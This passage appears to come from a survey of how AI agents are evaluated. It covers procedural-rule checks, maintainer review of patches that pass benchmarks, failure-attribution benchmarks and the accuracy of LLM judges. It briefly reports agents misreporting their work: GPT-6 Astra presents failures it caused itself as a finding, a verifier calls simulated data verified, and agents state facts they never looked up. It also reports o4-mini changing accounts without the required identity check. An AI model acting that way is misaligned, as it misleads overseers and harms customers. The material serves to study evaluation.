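Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect benchmark score in 58 traces, but 48 of these (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. The most common breach, accounting for 449 of the 723 in Claude's traces, was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which would hardly matter to a customer. In another 11 breaches, Claude did arithmetic in its reply instead of using a calculator tool. The paper's example, $248 + $259 = $507, is correct. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 48 traces broke a more serious rule, so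 the 83% is a poor guide to the risk of using the agent.

The counts for individual rules are more informative. o4-mini changed a customer's account without the required identity check seven times, while the other two models never did. Yet a shop that chose its model by the score for the order and combination of steps would pick o4-mini. It scored highest, with 80.6 compared with 59.2 for Claude, probably because it never combined text with a tool call.

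Following the rules was only loosely related to success. The score for output rules ranked a trace that passed the benchmark above one that failed 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The paper's main example also shows how a procedural check can be too strict. Claude correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, and AgentPex lowered the run's score partly because Claude hadn't fetched the records again to confirm the cancellations. Fetching them again is sensible, but AgentPex took the requirement from its own predicted plan, not from the rules it had extracted.

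### Order of steps in cloud operations

In one of the scenarios that Akshathala and colleagues used to test their four-part assessment, a GPT-4o agent had to secure a cloud storage folder that had exposed sensitive data to the public for five days. The procedure required it to investigate the exposure and turn on logging before it changed the access rules. The agent completed the task in all three runs but followed the required order in only one. The final settings are the same in either order, so checking them doesn't show which change came first. But if the agent turns on logging last, the company has no log of who used the folder before then.

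With three runs, the 95% Wilson interval for how often the agent follows the order is 6% to 79%. This is enough to show that such failures happen, but far too few runs to estimate how common they are. The other two scenarios also had three runs each.

In one of those, the agent had to reduce costs by shutting down underused servers, and company policy required approval from a review board. The agent stopped to ask for permission and scored 0% for task completion. A grader who looks only at the end result would treat an agent that waits for approval the same as one that does nothing. This agent still deserved criticism, because it consulted the policy in only one of its three runs.

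### Patches and reports that professionals would not accept

Tests can also pass work that a professional would send back. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, who decide which code changes enter a software project. They reviewed 296 patches, or proposed code changes, that AI agents using five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

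The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The maintainers' approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below the benchmark scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

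The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, and others broke code elsewhere in the project. The tests missed both kinds of error. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which makes them unsuitable for people who have to maintain the code. The mix of reasons varied by model. Most of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality, while GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Claude models.

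METR cautions that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after review, and that better prompting might remove many of the style problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so later models may do better. SWE-bench Verified has since lost favour because, as OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, scores increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training.

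The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work, for which no automated test exists. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and experimental design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without human help.

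In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye nevertheless count every task as failed, because a person would still have to find and correct the mistakes. Like the gate in PAE, this requires a run to meet every criterion. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the final report might find that conclusion reasonable, because the error is clear only from the experiment's setup.

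*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a later test of six models, including newer ones. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

The choice of tasks makes complete failure more likely. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart task from the first round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks once a model can do them leaves the ones that models fail, so the results describe only those tasks, not all of Epoch's work.

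### The case for grading only the result

A reader could accept all of this evidence and still reject grading an agent's procedure. The problems METR's maintainers found were in the finished code, and Epoch's graders mostly judged finished work. In the τ-bench airline runs, more than half of the violations were misstatements, which are part of what the agent delivers. On this view, the studies show only that existing outcome checks cover too little, and the remedy is to check outcomes more thoroughly.

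Procedural checks also reject good work, because most tasks have many valid paths. If an agent has to look up seven bookings, it can do so in 5,040 orders, and a check against a single reference sequence would mark 5,039 of them as wrong. Akshathala and colleagues concede that their expected sequences may not include every valid solution. An agent may even find a better method than the written procedure. If developers then adjust the agent to raise its procedural score, they will remove the improvement.

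An agent can also follow a procedure without achieving its purpose. For example, it could call the identity-check tool, ignore a negative answer and pay anyway, and a rule that only looks for the call would pass the run. Judging procedures adds errors made by the LLM judges that read the traces. Sharma and colleagues point out that one mistake can lower an agent's score under several overlapping rules.

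Coding benchmarks have a related problem. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers write the tests they include with a patch to validate one specific change, so tests that appear to grade the result can reject correct solutions that take another approach. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 problems and found valid patches for only one problem.

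These arguments are convincing where a grader can check everything that matters in the end result. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. Once it has accepted a proof of the right statement, it doesn't matter how many dead ends the agent explored. The same is often true of commissioned creative work, since a client who buys an animation rarely cares in which order the designer drew the frames. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects in fields such as graphic design, architecture and video. Human evaluators compare the AI's product with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's version.

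### Where the procedure matters

For many business tasks, the end result doesn't show everything that matters, such as whether the pipeline followed a rule that exists because of rare cases. Suppose one refund request in 200 comes from an impostor. A pipeline that never checks identity still pays the right person 99.5% of the time. A random test set of 50 requests has a 78% chance of containing no impostor, so grading by outcome would usually give this pipeline full marks.

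The shop should add impostors to its test set so that outcome grading can test whether the agent stops them, which is the purpose of the rule. This also catches an agent that runs the identity check and ignores the result. But it works only for dangers that the shop has thought of, and only before release. In live operation, the shop doesn't know which customers are impostors, so a record of a completed identity check is the best evidence it has.

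Other requirements concern the actions themselves. An agent that opens another customer's file without a reason violates that person's privacy, even if nothing in the database changes. The airline customer who agreed to $69 never consented to a charge of $209, whatever the correct price was. Audits are an extreme case, since much of what the client pays for is assurance that someone carried out certain checks.

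The procedure also matters when nobody can verify the result independently. The right conclusion of a new experiment isn't known yet, so a reviewer has to judge the researcher's conclusion by how they reached it. The mistaken token limit in Epoch's test is an example.

| Task | Is the result enough? | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Yes, if the statement is the right one | Nothing |
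| A commissioned animation | Usually | Whether the agent had the rights to the material it used |
| A software patch | Yes, if a maintainer reviews the code as well as the tests | Whether the agent changed anything outside the patch |
| A refund | No | The identity check, the customer's consent and the truth of the email |
| Securing an exposed storage folder | No | The investigation and logging before the change |
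| A research experiment | No | The settings, the failed runs and the analysis |

A team that needs procedural checks can avoid ruling out valid paths, mainly by replacing the reference sequence with a few constraints, such as "the identity check must succeed before any payment". Five steps can be ordered in 120 ways. A reference sequence permits only one of them, while a rule that one particular step must come before another permits 60.

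The team also has to decide which rules are binding. Sharma and colleagues ask whether an agent that skips the calculator and gets the sum right has made a mistake or found a useful shortcut, and they recommend that developers separate mandatory rules from advice in the instructions. Failing an otherwise successful run over one violation makes sense when the agent skips an identity check, but it is far too harsh when the agent makes a subjective comment. The shop can count and report those comments separately.

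## Finding where a failed run went wrong

Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail, using the run's trace. A person can do this for the five-stage refund pipeline by reading the trace. It takes much longer for agents that browse the web for a hundred steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs in Who&When, the benchmark that most work on the problem uses.

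### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who made the benchmark, call the target the decisive error. For a mistake by agent i at step t:

Δ(i, t) = 1 if correcting step t turns the failed run into a success, and 0 otherwise

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that agent-level accuracy is coarser because an agent usually acts several times, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

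Benchmarks differ on which mistake is decisive. Suppose the look-up stage reads order number 50417 as 50471, and a stage the shop has added only to compare the two numbers approves the wrong one. By the definition above, the look-up stage is at fault. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the step at which failure becomes inevitable, so it would identify the comparison as the decisive mistake, because that stage could still have saved the run. Both answers are useful to the shop, but each benchmark accepts only one as correct.

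### Scores on Who&When

The failed runs in Who&When are attempts at questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, a benchmark of web tasks. In 126 of the runs, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a team of agents for the question. These runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents for tasks such as browsing and reading files, and they have up to 130 steps.

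Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a model to find the error in a failed run's log. In the first, the model reads the whole log, then names the agent and the step at fault. In the second, it reads step by step and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. In the third, a binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. A log of 128 steps takes seven such decisions, and a single wrong decision permanently excludes the step with the error.

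The table gives the original accuracy of GPT-4o, in per cent, when it did not know the correct answer to the question.

| Method | CaptainAgent: agent | CaptainAgent: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

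On the CaptainAgent runs, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing. But although they were often wrong about single runs, all three correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures overall. A shop could count which stage a model identifies as the cause in each of hundreds of failed refunds, then inspect the stage identified most often first.

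Scores have since risen a lot. In October, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reported in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* step-level accuracy of 50.0% on the CaptainAgent runs and 32.8% on Magentic-One, ahead of the ten other methods they compared. Agent-level accuracy was 66.7% and 74.1%. The step-level lead on Magentic-One is only two runs, with 19 of 58 correct compared with 17 for the next best method. The main results again used GPT-4o, so the improvement since 2025 comes from the method. These results don't show how well the strongest current models would do.

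### Following the error back through a graph

A log lists steps in time order, but an error spreads from one step to another only if the later step uses the earlier one's output. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHIEF, a tool that turns the log into a graph before looking for the error.

In CHIEF, a language model first divides the run into subtasks, summarizes what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links steps that pass data to each other. For each subtask, the model then writes down the goal, necessary inputs, evidence to check and criteria for an acceptable result. CHIEF then works backwards from the last subtask, marking the results that don't meet the criteria and then the agents and steps that led to them.

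The last stage separates causes from consequences. If a marked step had sound inputs and produced a bad output, the error began there. If its inputs were already bad, CHIEF follows the links back to the step where good data first became bad. In a loop, it attributes the failure to the planner if the planner repeated the same instruction despite error messages, and to the executing agent if the planner changed its approach but the agent kept failing. CHIEF also discards errors that the system later corrected. In the run that refunded another customer's toaster, the email, payment and policy decision all follow correctly from the order record. The look-up stage received 50417 but requested 50471, so the error began there.

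CHIEF correctly identifies the step that caused the failure in 45.6% of the CaptainAgent runs and 29.3% of the Magentic-One runs. When it is also given the correct answer to the task, the first figure rises to 52.0% and the second stays the same. CHIEF uses human-written solutions to similar benchmark questions to divide runs into subtasks, an advantage that most companies would lack. According to the paper, an invented link in the graph can also lead to a wrong diagnosis.

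Liao and colleagues build a similar graph but search separately for errors that spread and for loops that make no progress. Each search returns at most two candidates, and a model judges which one, if repaired, would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, step-level accuracy on the CaptainAgent runs drops from 50% to 33%. Neither tool reruns anything, so the final "counterfactual" check in each is only a model's prediction of what would have happened.

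### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted spectrum analysis, a debugging technique for ordinary software. It treats code as suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. Their tool, FAMAS, repeats the failed task 20 times, and a language model converts each log into a list of agents, actions and resulting states, merging entries that mean the same thing. The basic score of an action is:

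suspicion = ½ × (a / (a + b) + a / (a + c))

Here a is the number of failed runs that contain the action, b the number of failed runs without it, and c the number of successful runs with it. Suppose the shop repeats a failed refund 20 times, and 12 of the 21 runs, including the original, fail. The model searches for the order by customer name instead of order number in ten of the failed runs and one successful run. This search scores 0.87. Reading the policy file, which the model does in every run, scores 0.79.

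FAMAS then adjusts the score for how often the action occurs and how typical it is of the agent. At the default setting, one adjustment multiplies an action's score by 7.6 if the action occurs twice in the original failed run, and by 1 if it occurs once. This helps find loops, but it can favour a repeated symptom over a cause that occurred once.

FAMAS reached 41.4% on Magentic-One, higher than either graph method, but only 23.8% on the shorter CaptainAgent runs. The comparison is not quite fair because FAMAS needs the correct answer to sort the reruns into successes and failures. It also merges equivalent actions, so if an agent makes the same bad search at steps 3 and 21, FAMAS doesn't have to identify which one was decisive.

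The reruns take a lot of time and tokens. An attribution took 38 minutes on average for a CaptainAgent run and over four hours for a Magentic-One run. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that analyzing Magentic-One runs this way used about 432,000 tokens per case, compared with 55,000 for CHIEF. Using fewer reruns reduces accuracy somewhat. FAMAS correctly located 54 of the 184 errors with twenty reruns and an average of 46 with five.

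### One judge and a shortened trace

A company that evaluates thousands of runs a day needs a cheaper method. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which Huawei uses on an internal platform. A language model first uses traces of past runs to write rules for recognizing suspicious outputs. For each new run, ordinary code applies these rules, removes repeated text and shortens the trace to 50,000 characters, cutting normal steps first to preserve warnings and errors. A single LLM judge then assesses the shortened trace against a rubric covering progress, evidence, tool use and recovery, and lists the steps where the run may have failed.

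The researchers compared it with AgentRx, which makes several model calls per run, on 73 failed runs from Magentic-One and the retail tasks of τ-bench. Both tools used GPT-5-mini.

| | LiteTrajEval | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found within three steps, Magentic-One | 83% | 45% |
| Errors found within three steps, retail | 82% | 59% |
| Cost of all 73 evaluations | $0.42 | $2.46 |
| Average time per run | 25 seconds | 219 seconds |

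The percentages cover only runs in which the tool reported a problem, which it did in nearly all Magentic-One runs and just under 90% of retail runs. They are not comparable with accuracy on Who&When, where a method must name the exact step in one guess, because LiteTrajEval can list several steps with no penalty for wrong ones. In one retail example, it listed three steps while AgentRx listed one. All 73 runs had failed, so the test doesn't show how often LiteTrajEval would report errors in a good run. The savings in cost and time are clearer than the gain in accuracy.

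### Where errors enter and when they show

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) traced errors from origin to symptom in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through and became visible a median of 5.5 steps later. This delay was 18 steps in Magentic-One and 5 in the CaptainAgent teams, and the longest was 126. Of the 95 errors, 40 were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 25 were fabrications, such as stating a fact the agent had never looked up.

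In 68 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure appeared. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of them. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Agents usually responded by making a new plan based on the same false belief.

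The study also judged which checks could have caught each error.

| Check | Runs in which it could have caught the error | Runs in which it was the most direct check |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge reads the evidence that the agent ignored | 70 | 11 |
| The system fixes the task's requirements and limits at the start | 64 | 17 |
| The agent compares its beliefs with the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
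| A rule stops runs that make no progress | 38 | 14 |
| The system stores no fact without its source | 36 | 20 |

Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough to fix 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

Claude did the annotation, and the study gives no figure for its agreement with human annotators. Nobody tested the checks either. The figure of 70 for an independent judge is probably too high in practice, since judges that read a whole failed run miss the decisive step in most Magentic-One cases. A judge that only has to notice a contradiction has an easier task, but it must also avoid stopping healthy runs.

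A text search, which didn't depend on Claude's judgment, showed that a model provider's content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Who&When attributes the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. Some of those agents may well have made serious mistakes before the crash, but the benchmark can't attribute a failure to the harness.

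### The MAST taxonomy

A team may also want to count kinds of failure. MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, divides failures into 14 kinds in three categories. Wang, Wen and colleagues applied it to their 95 runs, and the table shows the ten kinds they found at least five times. They gave each run about three labels on average.

| Category | Kinds of failure, with number of runs | Example from the refund pipeline |
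|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification (49), repeating steps (33), disobeying the role specification (7), not knowing when to stop (5) | The look-up stage fetches the same record forty times |
| Coordination between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (43), leaving the task (15), not asking for clarification (12) | The policy stage reasons that only the kettle qualifies, then approves $60 |
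| Verification of the task | Missing or incomplete verification (44), incorrect verification (44), stopping too early (22) | The reply stage confirms a refund that the payment service rejected |

These labels describe symptoms, so they don't locate the fault. In the 44 runs with incorrect verification, the failure began with a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a corrupted handover between agents in 6, a misread observation in 4 and a defective instruction in 2. A better verifier prompt might help catch some of these errors, but a verifier that receives the wrong task will still check the wrong thing.

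### What full traces add

Who&When mostly records what agents wrote and leaves out the prompts and context they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes it impossible to reliably identify what caused the failure in at least 21% of the Who&When runs. If the policy stage approves $60, for example, its output alone doesn't show whether the stage misread the policy or never received it.

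The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs with complete inputs, outputs, tool logs and system descriptions. An LLM agent that knew the correct answer and could search the full trace found the step where the run went wrong in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Its accuracy at identifying the agent at fault fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%. Removing only the inputs reduced accuracy more than removing only the system descriptions. A team that keeps OpenTelemetry's default settings, which leave out message content, therefore loses much of its ability to find errors later.

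Even with full traces, early errors were harder to locate than late ones. In Magentic-One, accuracy was 8% for the earliest third of decisive errors and 52% for the latest third. Early mistakes in a plan can look reasonable until a much later step fails.

### Whether a failure has one cause

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim et al., 2026) argues that models have scored badly because benchmarks accept only one answer. One expert may blame an agent for not searching the web first, while another considers its attempt to write code a reasonable start. For the paper's benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16% of the marked steps, and 56% had a mark from just one expert.

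MP-Bench ranks steps by how many experts marked them, then compares this ranking with one from repeated runs of a model. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and the top places count most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on Magentic-One runs and 0.79 on runs of automatically built teams, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. The MP-Bench paper concludes that the earlier poor results came from the benchmarks, not because the models lacked ability.

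That conclusion is too strong, because they changed the question, the scoring and most of the models at once. Scoring the same answers by both methods would show how much the single label matters. Their experts also marked every harmful step, and people can agree on the main mistake while disagreeing about lesser ones. When Chen and colleagues asked experts for a single decisive step, first-round agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a single label is far from arbitrary, but a model can still give a sensible answer and be marked wrong.

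Looking for a single cause can also fail because a run may have more than one. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. Suppose the refund pipeline skips the identity check and also pays $60 instead of $48. The run succeeds only if both mistakes are corrected, so neither is decisive if the rest of the run stays the same.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on experts' opinions because the location of each error is already known. Its makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 cases in which the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). However, *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of these runs have several acceptable answers, and inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own.

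### When a second run is needed

One trace is enough to locate a fault that contradicts something else in the trace or breaks a stated rule, if the trace contains the relevant inputs.

A single trace can't show that correcting a particular step would have saved the run. Testing this requires restarting the run from that step with the correction in place. When Chen and colleagues let their agent rerun systems from suspected steps, its accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, so reruns have helped only a little so far.

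A single successful rerun is also weak evidence. An agent that solves a task half the time will succeed in about half of its reruns without any correction. The shop should therefore restart several times from the same point, with and without the correction. If nine of ten corrected runs succeed and only two of ten uncorrected ones do, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.005 by Fisher's exact test). These reruns need a dummy payment service, because a restored agent can repeat a payment that has already gone through.

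Unchanged reruns are useful only if some of them succeed. If all 21 runs of the refund request fail, every action that occurs in all of them gets the maximum suspicion score of 1. The shop then needs to compare with a different pipeline or check the wiring directly, as with any constant fault.

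## How accurate the graders are

Every success rate comes from a grader, which can be a script with an answer key, an LLM judge or a person. All three make mistakes, so a team needs to know how often its grader passes bad runs and fails good ones.

### Answer keys and test scripts

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop software. Two LLM judges read every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the judges disagreed. Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the benchmark's scoring script rejected its work, and in 4.7% the task was broken.

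| Benchmark | Failures checked | Good work rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The kind of error depends on how the benchmark works. WebArena matches answers against expected text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench uses the live web, where a search engine's CAPTCHA blocked one agent. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena's scripts check specific fields in business records, which leaves less room for interpretation. But with only 24 runs, WorkArena's true error rate could be as high as 14%.

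These percentages apply only to failures. If a benchmark reports 60% success, the good work that was wrongly rejected is 10.7% of the remaining 40%, or about 4% of all tasks. Some reported successes may also be wrong, which would lower the true rate, but Dong and colleagues did not check any successes.

Errors were more common in the airline tasks of τ-bench. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 tasks had faults such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. If correct work were marked wrong on all 24, a perfect agent would score 52%. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 clean tasks, accuracy rose significantly across agents. Predictability also improved, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because a wrong key can make an agent fail every time, which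 counts as perfect consistency. The excluded tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of these changes.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with those of experts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of runs on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict, but it can make a useless judge look good. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 refund runs break a rule, a judge that never reports a violation still agrees with a careful clerk on 95% of runs.

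Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict. For the judge that never reports a violation, chance agreement is 95%, the same as its raw agreement, so κ is 0. A second judge catches 45 of the 50 violations and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 clean runs. Its raw agreement is lower, at 90%, but its chance agreement is 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95, or 82.4%, so κ is 0.43.

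Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If half of the runs broke the rule, the second judge would have a κ of 0.80 with the same skill. A κ from a benchmark with equal numbers of good and bad runs is therefore a poor guide to live traffic where violations are rare. Sensitivity (the share of real violations that the judge flags) and specificity (the share of clean runs that it does not flag) are better guides. Both are 90% for this judge.

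### LLM judges compared with experts

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of phone agents, which nine graduate students labelled as successes or failures. Six judging methods, each tested with five models, judged 76% to 91% of runs correctly. A simple prompt with 48 screenshots was about as accurate as the best purpose-built methods. Of two models examined more closely, one erred mostly by rejecting successful runs and the other mostly by accepting failed ones, so judges with similar accuracy can make a success rate look too low or too high.

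For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared twelve judges with expert labels on over 1,300 runs. No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures according to the experts. The benchmarks' own scripts had the opposite fault and rejected many successful runs.

A judge can be made much stricter. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Universal Verifier, which writes its criteria before it sees the run and selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. The paper compares it with two existing judges on 106 runs labelled by outside annotators.

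| Judge | Model | κ with annotators | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

On another 140 runs, the Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failures, but Rosset and colleagues had used those runs to develop it, so 8% is the fairer figure. The verifier also rejects almost a third of successful runs. That is acceptable for choosing training examples, where a bad example does more harm than a missing one, but it understates an agent's success rate.

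The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's measured success rate. On WebVoyager, the small agent Fara-7B scored 75% with the benchmark's own judge and 38% with the Universal Verifier. Given the errors in the table, the true rate is probably somewhere in between.

Judges that locate errors within a run need a second test, because a judge can point to the right step and give the wrong reason. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked professional data scientists to grade 1,131 criticisms that judges made of single steps in customer service and coding runs.

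| Judge | Criticisms | Right step and reason | Right step, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Even the best of these judges gave a wrong or inadequate explanation for about a quarter of its criticisms. Qwen3 made the fewest false criticisms but found fewer real errors, 216 compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. The study can't show how many errors all three missed, because the graders read whole runs but labelled only the steps that a judge had flagged.

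### Giving the judge tools or the answer

A trace may show that the pipeline requested a refund but not whether the money arrived. A judge with access to the payment service can check. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a judge that inspects files, databases and settings after the agent has finished, and that does not count the agent's claim of success as evidence.

In all three test environments, it accepted fewer failed runs than a judge that only viewed the recording. The share fell from 15% to 8% on Android phones, from 28% to 14% on desktop software and from 25% to 5% on scientific software. Part of the drop arose because the judge declined to decide in 18% to 30% of runs, and the researchers counted those as failures. They also treated the verdicts of the benchmarks' own scripts as correct, including those of OSWorld's scripts, which Dong and colleagues found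 unreliable. Still, when Sun and colleagues gave file and database access to a judge that could only view the screen, it decided more runs on Android without accepting more failed runs.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit in 516 labelled runs covering web research, file and database work, and office software. Tools and access to the environment raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by 0.13, to 0.72.

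Showing the judge a correct answer has less predictable effects. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on grading agents' tool-calling plans, with and without the correct plan. It compared their grades with those of a rule-based scorer, which had matched a human annotator on 92.7% of scores in a separate check. Without the correct plan, all six judges agreed with the scorer about equally well on the hardest requests, at roughly 77% to 82%. Combining all six did no better than using the best one alone, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

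With the correct plan as a reference, agreement rose for QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B but fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues suggest that these two judges penalized valid plans for differing from the reference. But on medium and hard requests, Gemini's agreement was the same with a plan for an unrelated task as with the correct one. Any reference plan, even an irrelevant one, may therefore have made Gemini stricter.

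A judge may grade more accurately with notes on what each part of a task requires than with one full solution. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a κ of 0.84 to 0.92 between a human and a judge that had such notes. That test covered only 73 subgoals in 20 samples for its main agent, and it counted ambiguous cases as agreement, which raises κ.

### Preference for a model's own output

A judge may favour text written by the model it runs on. This would affect any evaluation that uses one model as both agent and judge, as Procedure-Aware Evaluation did with GPT-5. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) measured the bias in 20 models and found that more capable models were not reliably less biased. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that some of what researchers measure as self-preference is noise.

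The evidence for self-preference is weaker in agent traces. Pisupati and colleagues found no significant self-preference in any of their judges. Verma and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was unusually generous when grading the order of its own tool calls, but not on their other measures. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a Gemini judge agreed with people about GPT-5.4 Mini's runs slightly better than a GPT judge did, though on only 32 runs. A team can avoid most of the risk by using a judge from a different model family, but it still has to test that judge.

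### Human raters

Researchers usually test judges against human labels, but annotators often disagree with each other. In the study of phone agents, pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of runs. If their mistakes were independent and equally frequent, each annotator was wrong about 6% of the time. A perfect judge would then match a single annotator on about 94% of runs, and a higher score would suggest that a judge had learned the annotator's mistakes. The annotators reduced this problem by discussing their disagreements before settling on a label.

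On the 106 runs labeled by Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators, κ between annotators ranged from 0.53 to 0.57. The Universal Verifier's κ of 0.58 is therefore about as high as a test against these labels can be expected to show. This test can't distinguish the verifier from another annotator, but that doesn't mean the verifier is nearly always right.

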